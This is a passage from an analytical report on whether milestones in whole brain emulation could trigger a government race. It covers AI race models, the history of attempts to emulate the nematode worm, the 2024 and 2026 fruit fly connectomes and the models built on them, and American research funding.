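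Suppose two teams compete with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both are completely safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would be 0.55 × 0.9, or slightly under 50 per cent. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

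If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A weak team takes larger risks than a strong one because it has no other way to win. The stronger team still always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

When both capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.4, and the runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.3 and a score of 1.5. At this level of enmity the runner-up gets nothing from letting the leader win, so it would take that chance. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.1, equal to its lead in capability, which makes the chance of disaster 90 per cent. If each team had known only its own capability, the leader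 would have chosen a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster would have been 5 per cent.

Public information can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities were 1.5 and 0.3, the leader would see that it was safe from its rival and take every precaution. With only private information, it would choose a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25 per cent risk. Over all possible pairs, however, public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones, and the average chance of disaster with it is 5/12, about 42 per cent.

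The same formulas give different results for other values of µ and *e*, again with two teams.

| µ | *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest under complete ignorance, when nobody knows any team's capabilities. Public information is riskier than private information in most rows, but safer in the fourth, where skill matters less and enmity is moderate. Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60 per cent. A milestone that drew three more governments into the race could therefore be dangerous even if they learned nothing about one another from it.

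### How far the information result holds

The runner-up is such a strong threat because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, replaced this rule with one in which a better score only makes winning more likely. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races it is often safer, because teams that are far apart compete less hard and cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances. They also let the losers' carelessness contribute to the risk, which made the race more dangerous under plausible assumptions.

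Capability would probably matter less in a race for brain emulation than the original model assumes. Two laboratories of nearly equal ability might finish years apart because one chose the wrong kind of neuron model. That favours openness about capabilities, at least until the modelling problem is solved. If only scanning and computing then remained, the state with more capacity for both would be much more likely to win.

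The original model also has each team choose its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contrasts such static models with newer ones in which rivals can watch and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race of the newer kind between two firms. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slow pace. One would expect the opposite from the static model. If rivals can see each other, each can hold back on condition that the other does too, and can notice if the other stops holding back.

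In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the original paper, one commenter objected that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous. A milestone can have this effect because a government learns from it about the technology as well as about its rivals. RAND, an American policy research organisation, concludes from its model that incentives will favour a race towards advanced AI until states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. A mouse emulation that behaved erratically in public might add to that knowledge, while one that worked perfectly might only persuade governments that the rewards of brain emulation were real.

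### What a published map tells rivals

In the model, a team's capability is one number, but a government's ability to emulate a brain depends on scanning, modelling and compute. A published map gives some evidence about scanning. If one country's laboratories mapped a whole mouse brain years before anyone else could, other governments would learn that the country was ahead in microscopes and tracing software, but very little about its neuron models. The laboratories would not learn from the map how close they were to an emulation.

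Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI teams may know what money, people and knowledge they have but not how hard the problem is, so in practice they do not know their own capability. This describes brain emulation well today. In their model, a map leaves governments close to the condition in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, which is the safest of the model's three information conditions.

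Open publication also gives the data to everyone who downloads a map, an effect the model leaves out. This can improve a laggard's position without revealing how good the laggard's models are. A leader that wanted to keep its advantage might stop publishing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing would promote secrecy and make cooperation on safety research much harder. If a milestone triggered a race, later milestones might therefore never become public.

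A validated mouse emulation would be much more informative than a map, because it would show both the laboratory and other governments that the laboratory's models worked and that the problem could be solved. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between a race and a moratorium, suggests that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident front-runner to race. When the requirement is uncertain, neither state can be sure of winning. If the same holds for emulation, a front-runner would have more reason to race after a working mouse emulation than after a map.

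### Open research and computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively recommend that researchers develop emulation in the open, with published methods and free software. They think openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that emulations run on, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

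Whether open emulation software would prevent a monopoly depends on computer security, because an emulation can run on anybody's hardware. If every government and company had the software and computers were secure, each could run only as many emulations as its own machines could hold, and no single group would have a monopoly. If processing time were easy to steal, open software would help the best attackers, who could take over other people's machines and fill them with copies of themselves or their allies. Eckersley and Sandberg cite some arguments that computers can be made secure enough, but do not treat the question as settled.

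They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. This conflicts with the case for early warning, which favours solving the modelling first.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the 2026 forum post about partial brain emulations, gives a reason to doubt openness even if computers are secure. It argues that public AI safety research has sped up AI capabilities without working out how to make advanced AI safe, and it predicts that published emulation research will follow the same pattern. It also argues that secrecy would not solve the problem, because a small isolated group probably could not find the answer. This argument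 counts against publishing neuron models much more than against publishing maps.

Open research helps governments that want to agree on limits, because they can see what they are negotiating about. Zanichelli and colleagues have released 24 datasets on the state of the field and a calculator for the cost of an emulation project. A ministry could use these to plan a programme, or to learn that its rivals were further from success than it had feared.

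### The same headline at five years and at thirty

If a newspaper reported that a laboratory had emulated a mouse, whether a government responded with a crash programme might depend mainly on how long its advisers thought human emulation would take. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that being first is worth $10 trillion on the day human emulation works. A programme costs $20 billion a year until then and raises the government's chance of being first by ten percentage points. The government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

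| | Human emulation in 5 years | Human emulation in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the better chance | $784 billion | $231 billion |
| Present cost of the programme | $87 billion | $307 billion |
| Net value of starting now | +$697 billion | −$76 billion |

The programme is a bargain at five years and a loss at thirty. It breaks even at about 26 years.

With a $100 trillion prize, starting now would be worth about $2 trillion even if emulation were thirty years away. But if starting 25 years from now raised the chance of winning by the same ten percentage points, waiting would save $282 billion in today's money, whatever the prize. To justify that extra cost, an early start would have to raise the chance of winning by a further 12 points with a $10 trillion prize, but by only slightly more than one point with a $100 trillion prize. A government that thinks emulation is thirty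 years off can therefore usually wait, unless it believes that the prize is enormous and that a rival's head start would be hard to overcome.

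## The nematode: four decades with a complete wiring map

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm with only 302 neurons. Forty years after biologists published its wiring map, nobody has turned the map into a working emulation.

### Fifteen years of tracing by hand

In the early 1960s Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, looked for an animal simple enough that he could describe its whole nervous system. He wanted interesting behaviour, convenient genetics and a body small enough to slice for an electron microscope. Emmons (2015) writes in *The beginning of connectomics* that Brenner collected some candidates from local ponds. The first *C. elegans* he tried gave poor images because it was a dormant larva with an impenetrable skin, and he had to ask for a second attempt.

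Nichol Thomson, a technician, cut the worms into long series of very thin slices and photographed them. John White, who joined in 1969, tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but the machine filled a room and had only 64 kilobytes of memory. He and Eileen Southgate, another technician, did the work by hand instead. Southgate printed the images on large sheets, and they wrote a coloured number on each neuron and followed it from sheet to sheet. When two numbers turned out to mark branches of the same cell, they had to erase one whole track and renumber it.

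Mapping the worm's nervous system took 15 years. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, in 340 journal pages. At the $16,500 per neuron quoted earlier, the map cost about $5 million in today's money.

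No single series of slices covered the whole worm, so the map combines several animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male. The overlapping parts matched well enough for the team to join them, and when biologists later made neurons glow in living worms, they found just one tracing error. But the labour put everyone else off, and according to Emmons, nobody tried to make another such map until computers could help, around the end of the century. His laboratory then finished the male worm's tail in two years. Researchers now have about ten worm connectomes.

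The map did explain some behaviour. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston used it to pick out neurons that probably sensed touch, killed those cells with a laser, and found that the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. But most of the worm's behaviour depends on a dense ring of neurons around its throat, where the map showed no clear circuits. A signal could get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps, and the images did not show whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

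### OpenWorm and Nemaload

An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) traces attempts to simulate the worm back to a 1991 model of its crawling. Two teams planned more ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither project got underway. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement. Their worm responded to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond correctly. Later modellers have often done the same. If modellers choose the values to produce a behaviour, seeing the model produce it is weak evidence that the values are right.

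OpenWorm, an open-source project that a loose group of academics began in 2011, aimed to simulate the whole animal. Its organisers planned first to connect the neurons to a simulated body, whose movements would show whether the neurons were behaving sensibly, according to a message reprinted in the blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team estimated the others from other species. The model can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that its neurons get no sensory feedback from the body they drive, and that the model does not yet follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn. In 2015 the project's coordinator, Stephen Larson, said it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards where we need to get". According to Asterisk, there has been little progress since then because of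 a lack of data.

David Dalrymple, who started a project called Nemaload at MIT, thought the map was of little use for emulation. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the components. He planned to use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to stimulate single neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. He would use a statistical model to choose each new experiment based on the results so far.

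In 2011 he expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He put the chance of a complete functional simulation existing at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that $1 million of seed money would have kept it going longer.

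Dalrymple made his forecast in the comments on Kaufman's review, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (2011). Kaufman looked at the same failed projects and concluded that whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away, while Dalrymple expected human emulation within his own lifetime. The map had been public for 25 years by then and had not settled the disagreement, so a government asking for expert advice could have heard either answer.

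Press coverage was also misleading. In 2014 Smithsonian magazine ran the headline "We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body" about a small robot with a controller based on the worm's connectome. Kaufman found in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the robot's maker had apparently set the strength of every connection to plus one or minus one, rather than measuring or learning it.

### Recordings and models since 2023

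In 2021 Dalrymple still knew of no published experiment that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. Randi and colleagues published one in 2023. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light, watched the others respond, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say the signals often took routes other than those predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

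Also in 2023, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. They captured about 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 images a second, which is too slow for fast signals. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) treats this as the best coverage achieved in the worm, but it is only half of the nervous system.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the underlying biology. The networks could use a worm's recent neural activity to predict its activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They did not model behaviour or the senses, so by this report's definitions they are simulations, not emulations. For the type of network that gained most from extra data, doubling the data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend held, predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes,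 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, is much closer to an emulation. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and places them in a simulated body with 96 muscles. Unlike OpenWorm's neurons, they receive feedback from the body and its surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. When the researchers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it had trouble moving forwards.

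But BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the neurons and reproduces only this one kind of behaviour. Its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping them with similar cells. They then searched for synapse properties that reproduced the activity seen in real worms. Schons calls both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable for their small budgets, but finds their behaviour limited and often inaccurate.

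### The missing measurements

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, who says the worm shows that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add data on the chemistry of each connection and images of activity throughout the animal while it behaves.

Chemical signalling is a large gap in simulations of the worm. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use to signal to one another, often over a distance. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes any of them. Modellers also lack most of the numbers that describe how each neuron and synapse responds electrically, and many wiring maps record gap junctions incompletely.

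The existing data also come from different worms. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that this makes it hard to combine the wiring with the chemistry and the recordings. Two worms of the same age may differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, even though mostly the same neurons touch each other. Averaging measurements from many animals could also give a model ion channel values that fall between the combinations that work, a problem described in the first section.

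Boyden and Körding therefore want to stimulate and record every neuron in a living worm, then map the wiring and molecules of the same worm, and repeat this in many animals. To test the resulting model, they might remove an ion channel from it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel. They think the tools now exist. In 2023 they and their colleagues had already proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. Those experiments would take thousands of hours, and the group has not published a budget.

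None of this would show that a model had captured an individual worm. Kaufman suggested a test for that in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same signal, scan them, and see whether each simulated worm responded as its original had. This is a version of the test that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for insects and snails. Existing models cannot be tested this way, because their connection strengths do not come from any particular worm.

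### What forty years of failure suggest

The worm was fully scanned by 1986, and an ordinary computer can now run a model of its 302 neurons. The remaining obstacles are modelling and the data it needs. A government that took the map as a sign that emulation was close would have been wrong for forty years. Work on the fruit fly has already gone somewhat better, since models built on its map predict some of its behaviour, so the delay need not be this long for every species.

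But the long failure is also poor evidence that emulation is far away. A commenter on the 2021 post compared the problem to landing a rocket upright. Airliners could land automatically by 1964, but nobody landed a rocket upright until the 1990s. A failed attempt by a poorly funded laboratory in the 1970s would not have shown that the problem needed centuries. Brain emulation has also had few researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to it, across all species.

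How discouraging the record looks depends mostly on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to estimate the chance of success from a run of failures alone. After *n* years of failure, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of a worm emulation in the next ten years is 10/51, or about 20 per cent, counting from the 1986 map. It is 10/14, or 71 per cent, counting from 2023, when researchers first published the kind of experiment Dalrymple had wanted. The rule leaves out everything else known about worms, so neither figure is much of a forecast.

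The worm's situation is also what we would see before an abrupt success. Its wiring map is complete, so an emulation could follow almost at once if somebody fixed the models, whereas a human emulation would have to wait until somebody scanned a whole human brain in similar detail. Governments would still learn far more from a worm emulation than they did from the worm map, especially if its makers had learned to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Researchers hope to use such a method on brains too large to record. The method might need substantial changes first, since most of the worm's neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage, whereas mammalian neurons mostly fire in spikes.

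Some evidence suggests that progress will be gradual. The prediction error in Simeon's networks fell steadily as the data grew. The detailed models also already reproduce crawling, whereas in Bostrom's abrupt case they would still do nothing useful. The crawling is weak evidence, though, because modellers tuned many of the missing values to get realistic activity or movement.

### Whether any government took notice

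It is not established whether any government saw strategic value in the worm map. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from scientists' recollections and what is known about funding, not from a search of government records or news reports from the time.

Even neuroscientists paid little attention at first. Emmons reports that the audience at a 1981 meeting seemed so indifferent that White gave away his meal tickets and went home, and that White felt his talk at a major symposium in 1983 "went down like a lead balloon". Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council had supported the laboratory for years without periodic reviews, which suggests that it regarded the project as basic science and was in no hurry for results.

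Later funding does not look like a race either. Larson was still calling for a dedicated worm institute in 2021, and Zanichelli and colleagues were still proposing one in 2025. Governments were, however, willing to spend heavily on brain simulation in general. In 2013 the European Union committed about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, whose founder had promised to simulate a human brain. Dalrymple had given up on the worm a year earlier for lack of about €1 million.

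## The fruit fly: complete maps in 2024 and 2026

On 2 October 2024, *Nature* published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, along with a working model. A second map followed in September 2026, this one of a male's brain and nerve cord. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games.

### The female brain

The first map comes from FlyWire, an online collaboration centred on Princeton University. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. They started from public electron microscope images of one female's brain, taken by another group. They realigned the images, had software trace every neuron, and put the result online for people to correct. At first, fly laboratories around the world proofread whichever neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help from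 volunteers. The proofreading took about 33 person-years.

The finished map contains 139,255 neurons of more than 8,400 types, joined by 54.5 million synapses. Its nearest predecessor, the "hemibrain", had only about 20,000 mostly complete neurons, because the others extended beyond the imaged block.

Proofreaders checked the tracing by going over 826 neurons again. The original shapes scored 99.2 per cent against the corrected ones, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added volume. But the map includes only about 42 per cent of the about 130 million synapses that software found in the images, because many of them sit on fine twigs that nobody reattached to a neuron.

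The missing synapses do less damage than they might, because neurons that influence each other strongly usually share many synapses. If each synapse had an independent 42 per cent chance of inclusion, a connection of ten synapses would disappear about once in 230 cases. The true rate is probably higher, since losing one twig can remove several synapses together. The map omits all electrical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to show them.

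In most respects, one fly's brain is a good guide to another's. Where FlyWire overlaps with the hemibrain, the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agree. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies much more. One fly's map may therefore be enough to emulate reflexes shared by the whole species, but emulating a particular fly would require a map of that fly's own mushroom body.

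### The male brain and nerve cord

Google Research made the second map with partners in Cambridge and elsewhere, including the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation. *Cell* published it on 3 September 2026, but most of it had been public for eleven months, since Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) released the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* with downloadable data. A government that followed the field closely would have known about the map long before it made headlines.

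Seven microscopes imaged the male fly over 13 months. Each used an ion beam to shave thin layers off a block of tissue and photographed each fresh surface, at a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction. Neural networks traced the cells, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. The map covers 166,691 neurons in the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The female map stops at the neck, so it shows only part of the neurons that carry commands to the legs and wings. With the male map, researchers can follow a route from the eye or the antenna to the motor neurons.

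News reports gave very different numbers of connections. The New Indian Express, in *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, seems to have used the total number of synaptic contacts the software detected, which Berg and colleagues put at 312 million. In 40.1 per cent of these, both ends belong to a proofread neuron, which gives the more common figure of about 125 million. Counting each pair of connected neurons only once gives 25.6 million. About 18 per cent of the contacts the software detected were false, and it missed about 19 per cent of the real ones.

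The two complete maps came out within two years, but the human labour per neuron did not fall. Proofreaders completed about 4,200 neurons per person-year for the female map and 3,800 for the male one. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different images and software, and the male map includes the nerve cord. At either rate, a mouse brain would need more than 16,000 person-years, so any plan to map one depends on automating most of the proofreading.

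### How Shiu and colleagues made the map run

For their model of the fly brain, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, chose some of the simplest rules for neurons that are still biologically plausible. They built it in four steps:

1. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and set the strength of each connection according to the number of synapses in it.
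2. They gave each connection a sign, using software that predicts which chemical a neuron releases. In flies, acetylcholine usually excites the receiving cell, while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit it.
3. They gave every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equation. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises with excitation and leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets, and the signal reaches the next neurons 1.8 milliseconds later.
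4. They left the whole brain silent, switched on a chosen group of sensory neurons, and recorded which other neurons fired.

If *v* is a neuron's voltage, *V* its resting voltage and *g* the input it has recently received, the equations are

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*))/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5,

with time in milliseconds. Each incoming spike adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* for every synapse in the connection, or subtracts that amount if the connection is inhibitory. This 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The other electrical values came from earlier work on flies.

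If one neuron excites another through 100 synapses, a single spike adds 27.5 millivolts to *g*, but *g* fades so quickly that the second neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 it needs to fire. If another spike arrives five milliseconds later, the second neuron fires. Whether a neuron fires in the model therefore depends on how many signals reach it close together in time, as well as on which neurons connect to it.

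### Predictions about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. The motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They then tested 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. They bred flies in which light would activate a single type, switched on the light and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. Overall, 95 per cent of its predictions were correct, but guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because only 14 types moved the proboscis. The 10 correct predictions out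 of 11 are better evidence for the model than the overall score.

In the model, a class of taste neuron that responds to low levels of salt suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results. The first contradicted earlier work, which suggested that these neurons help attract flies to salt.

To study grooming, the team switched on the model's 147 touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae. This made the cells that biologists already knew were important for antennal grooming fire. Two groups of these sensory neurons connect directly to one of those cells, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would excite the cell strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Someone looking only at the direct connections would probably have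 expected both groups to excite it strongly.

The team could check 164 predictions in all against experiments, and 91 per cent agreed. Without the test of 106 types, where most of the correct answers were "no", 84 per cent agreed.

Some of the mistakes have likely explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. This may be why the model failed on one inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitor. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in Usnea that neurons need to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea. Usnea may therefore rely on chemical signals that the wiring map does not show.

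Most of this model's predictions were right despite its known faults, unlike those of the models in Bostrom's abrupt scenario, which is some evidence that progress in modelling will be gradual. But feeding and grooming involve short routes from a sense organ to a muscle. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4 per cent of those in the model. The model's neurons also start out silent, which avoids the difficulty of keeping a whole brain active without causing something like a seizure.

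The model is also not an emulation of the particular fly whose brain was mapped. The team tested it against other flies, on reflexes common to the species, and its connections do not change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, say the field lacks standard criteria for judging emulations. They want tests to include behaviour in a simulated body and responses to controlled interference. Shiu's experiments are a good example of the second kind of test for two small circuits.

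### Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft

Two days after the *Cell* paper, a virtual fly was flapping around a glass room in the video game Minecraft. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), an excited article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, built it with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes versions that other programmers soon made, including one by Alex Wormuth that plays the 1993 shooting game Doom and one by Jessica Paquette that controls Mario in Super Mario 64.

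To make the map control a game, a programmer has to add equations for the neurons, a way to turn the game's images into sensory signals, and a way to turn neural activity into the game's controls. Much of the Doom version is the programmer's design.

| Part of the Doom system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The map |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | Equations added to the map |
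| Which visual neurons receive the brightness and colour of the screen | Wormuth's design |
| Which neural activity means move, turn or shoot | Wormuth's design |
| A pulse to two dopamine-releasing neurons when the player takes damage | Wormuth's design |

Flies have no neurons for firing a gun, so someone had to choose which neurons would control the gun in Doom. ilsoftware.it, an Italian technology site, warns readers not to imagine a digital fly playing the game by itself. In Shiu's feeding experiments, by contrast, the inputs were the fly's own taste neurons and the output was the motor neuron that moves its proboscis. These neurons have the same roles in a real fly, so the model's predictions could be tested against one.

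The dopamine pulse in Doom is supposed to help the network learn to avoid damage. But a connectome contains no learning rule, so somebody would have to add one.

Leong concludes that the games help to validate the map's real-world usefulness. They show that the data are easy to download and run, but to show that the fly's particular wiring mattered, a programmer would have to shuffle the connections, as Shiu did, and see whether the player got worse. Paquette's Mario hopped about and ran into walls, which a scrambled network might also do. 新智元 suggests a similar test for the Minecraft fly, along with switching off some of the neurons.

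### What it would take to upload a fly

About six months before the game demonstrations, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, produced a more ambitious simulation. According to 新智元, Eon connected a model of the FlyWire brain to a body in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed. Elon Musk and others expressed amazement. Shiu's 2024 paper lists Eon as his present address.

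Real flies also walk, groom and feed, so Eon's demonstration, unlike Doom, could be compared with the animal's behavior. But a realistic-looking walk is weak evidence that anyone has uploaded a fly. The female map stops at the neck, so it lacks the nerve-cord circuits that coordinate the legs. Eon's engineers must have controlled the legs in some other way, and a smooth walk might come more from their controller than from the brain model.

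A company that claimed to have uploaded a fly would need to show that the brain model caused the behaviour. For example, it could disable the same neurons in the model and in living flies and check that behaviour changed in the same way in both. The model would also have to pass the test of trained behaviour that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for insects.

The difference between a demonstration and an upload matters for the trigger claim. For the Minecraft fly, Smith had a finished map, a standard neuron model and an AI system to write the code, none of which solves the modelling problems that held up OpenWorm. 新智元 nevertheless concluded from the fly that whole brain emulation was coming within reach of individual hobbyists, and pointed out that OpenWorm had needed more than a decade to make a much smaller animal wriggle. An official who believed this might think human emulation was close.

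### American funding after each map

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for this kind of research. It funds tools for studying the brain, including methods for mapping connections, and its stated purpose is to understand and treat brain disorders. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, its money comes from a base budget that Congress sets each year and a supplement under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed the supplement's annual amounts in advance, up to 2026.

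| Date | Event | BRAIN Initiative budget |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Congress passes the 2024 budget | $402 million, down from $680 million |
| 2 October 2024 | *Nature* publishes the female map | |
| March 2025 | Congress passes the 2025 budget | $321 million |
| October 2025 | The male map appears as a preprint | |
| February 2026 | Congress passes the 2026 budget | $429 million |
| June 2026 | A House committee approves a 2027 bill | No direct Cures Act money |
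| 3 September 2026 | *Cell* publishes the male map | |

In the first budget after the female map, Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's funding by a fifth. The size of the cut followed the Cures Act schedule set in 2016, but Congress could have chosen a different amount. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the 2025 law mostly held NIH at its previous level of funding, with the main exception of the account that included the BRAIN money, which Congress reduced to the scheduled amount. If any legislators saw the fly map as the start of a race, they did not persuade Congress to maintain the programme's funding.

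Most of the 2026 increase was not a response to the male map. Of the extra $108 million, $104 million came from the old schedule, and the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) puts the rise in base funding at $4 million. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports that the president had proposed cutting NIH as a whole by nearly 40 per cent that year and that Congress rejected the cut. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) also describes cancelled neuroscience grants and fewer new ones. A government racing to emulate the brain would be unlikely to propose such a cut or cancel such grants.

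The Cures Act money ends with the 2026 budget. If nothing replaces it and the base stays at $234 million, the BRAIN Initiative will lose 45 per cent of its funding in 2027. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to prevent this. The chair of the coalition behind the letter made the usual argument for medical research, that it would lead to future treatments, and did not appeal to rivalry with other countries.

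Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* that the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 34 votes to 28 in June 2026. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill contains no direct Cures Act funding. This was an early stage, before the Senate's version. The committee also voted before the *Cell* paper and the game demonstrations, although the preprint had been public for eight months.

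These budgets are good evidence that the female map did not lead Congress to expand the BRAIN Initiative. They are much weaker evidence about the American government as a whole, because a defence or intelligence agency could fund emulation work from its own budget.

### Britain, China and the press

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Britain announced the male map in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), on the day *Cell* published it. Brenner's group mapped the worm at this publicly funded laboratory, and some of its researchers helped make the fly map. The laboratory presented the result as a chance to compare male and female brains in detail. UK Research and Innovation, the country's public research funder, drew attention to the circuits behind male courtship and female egg-laying. Both organisations treated the map as a contribution to biology.

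It is unclear how the Chinese government and the European Union reacted to the map. An enthusiastic article on a Chinese technology site shows that the map attracted interest in China, but not what officials thought. This is a large gap in the test, because a response from one government would be enough to make the map a trigger.

Little of the press coverage dealt with strategy. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), an article on a conservative American site, used the map in an argument about sex differences and noted that nobody had mapped a human brain. The remarks most likely to interest a defence ministry came from Carlos Ribeiro, whose team in Lisbon contributed to the map. Quoted in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, he said the map offered a technical roadmap for doing the same in mice and humans, and that the fly's efficient brain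 might suggest better designs for artificial systems.

A government that took up either idea would not need to map another fly first. Google and Janelia have released the male map under a licence that lets anyone use it, so a ministry could immediately fund neuron models or work on larger brains. Such a programme might attract little attention at first, because it could begin with a few modellers using downloaded data.

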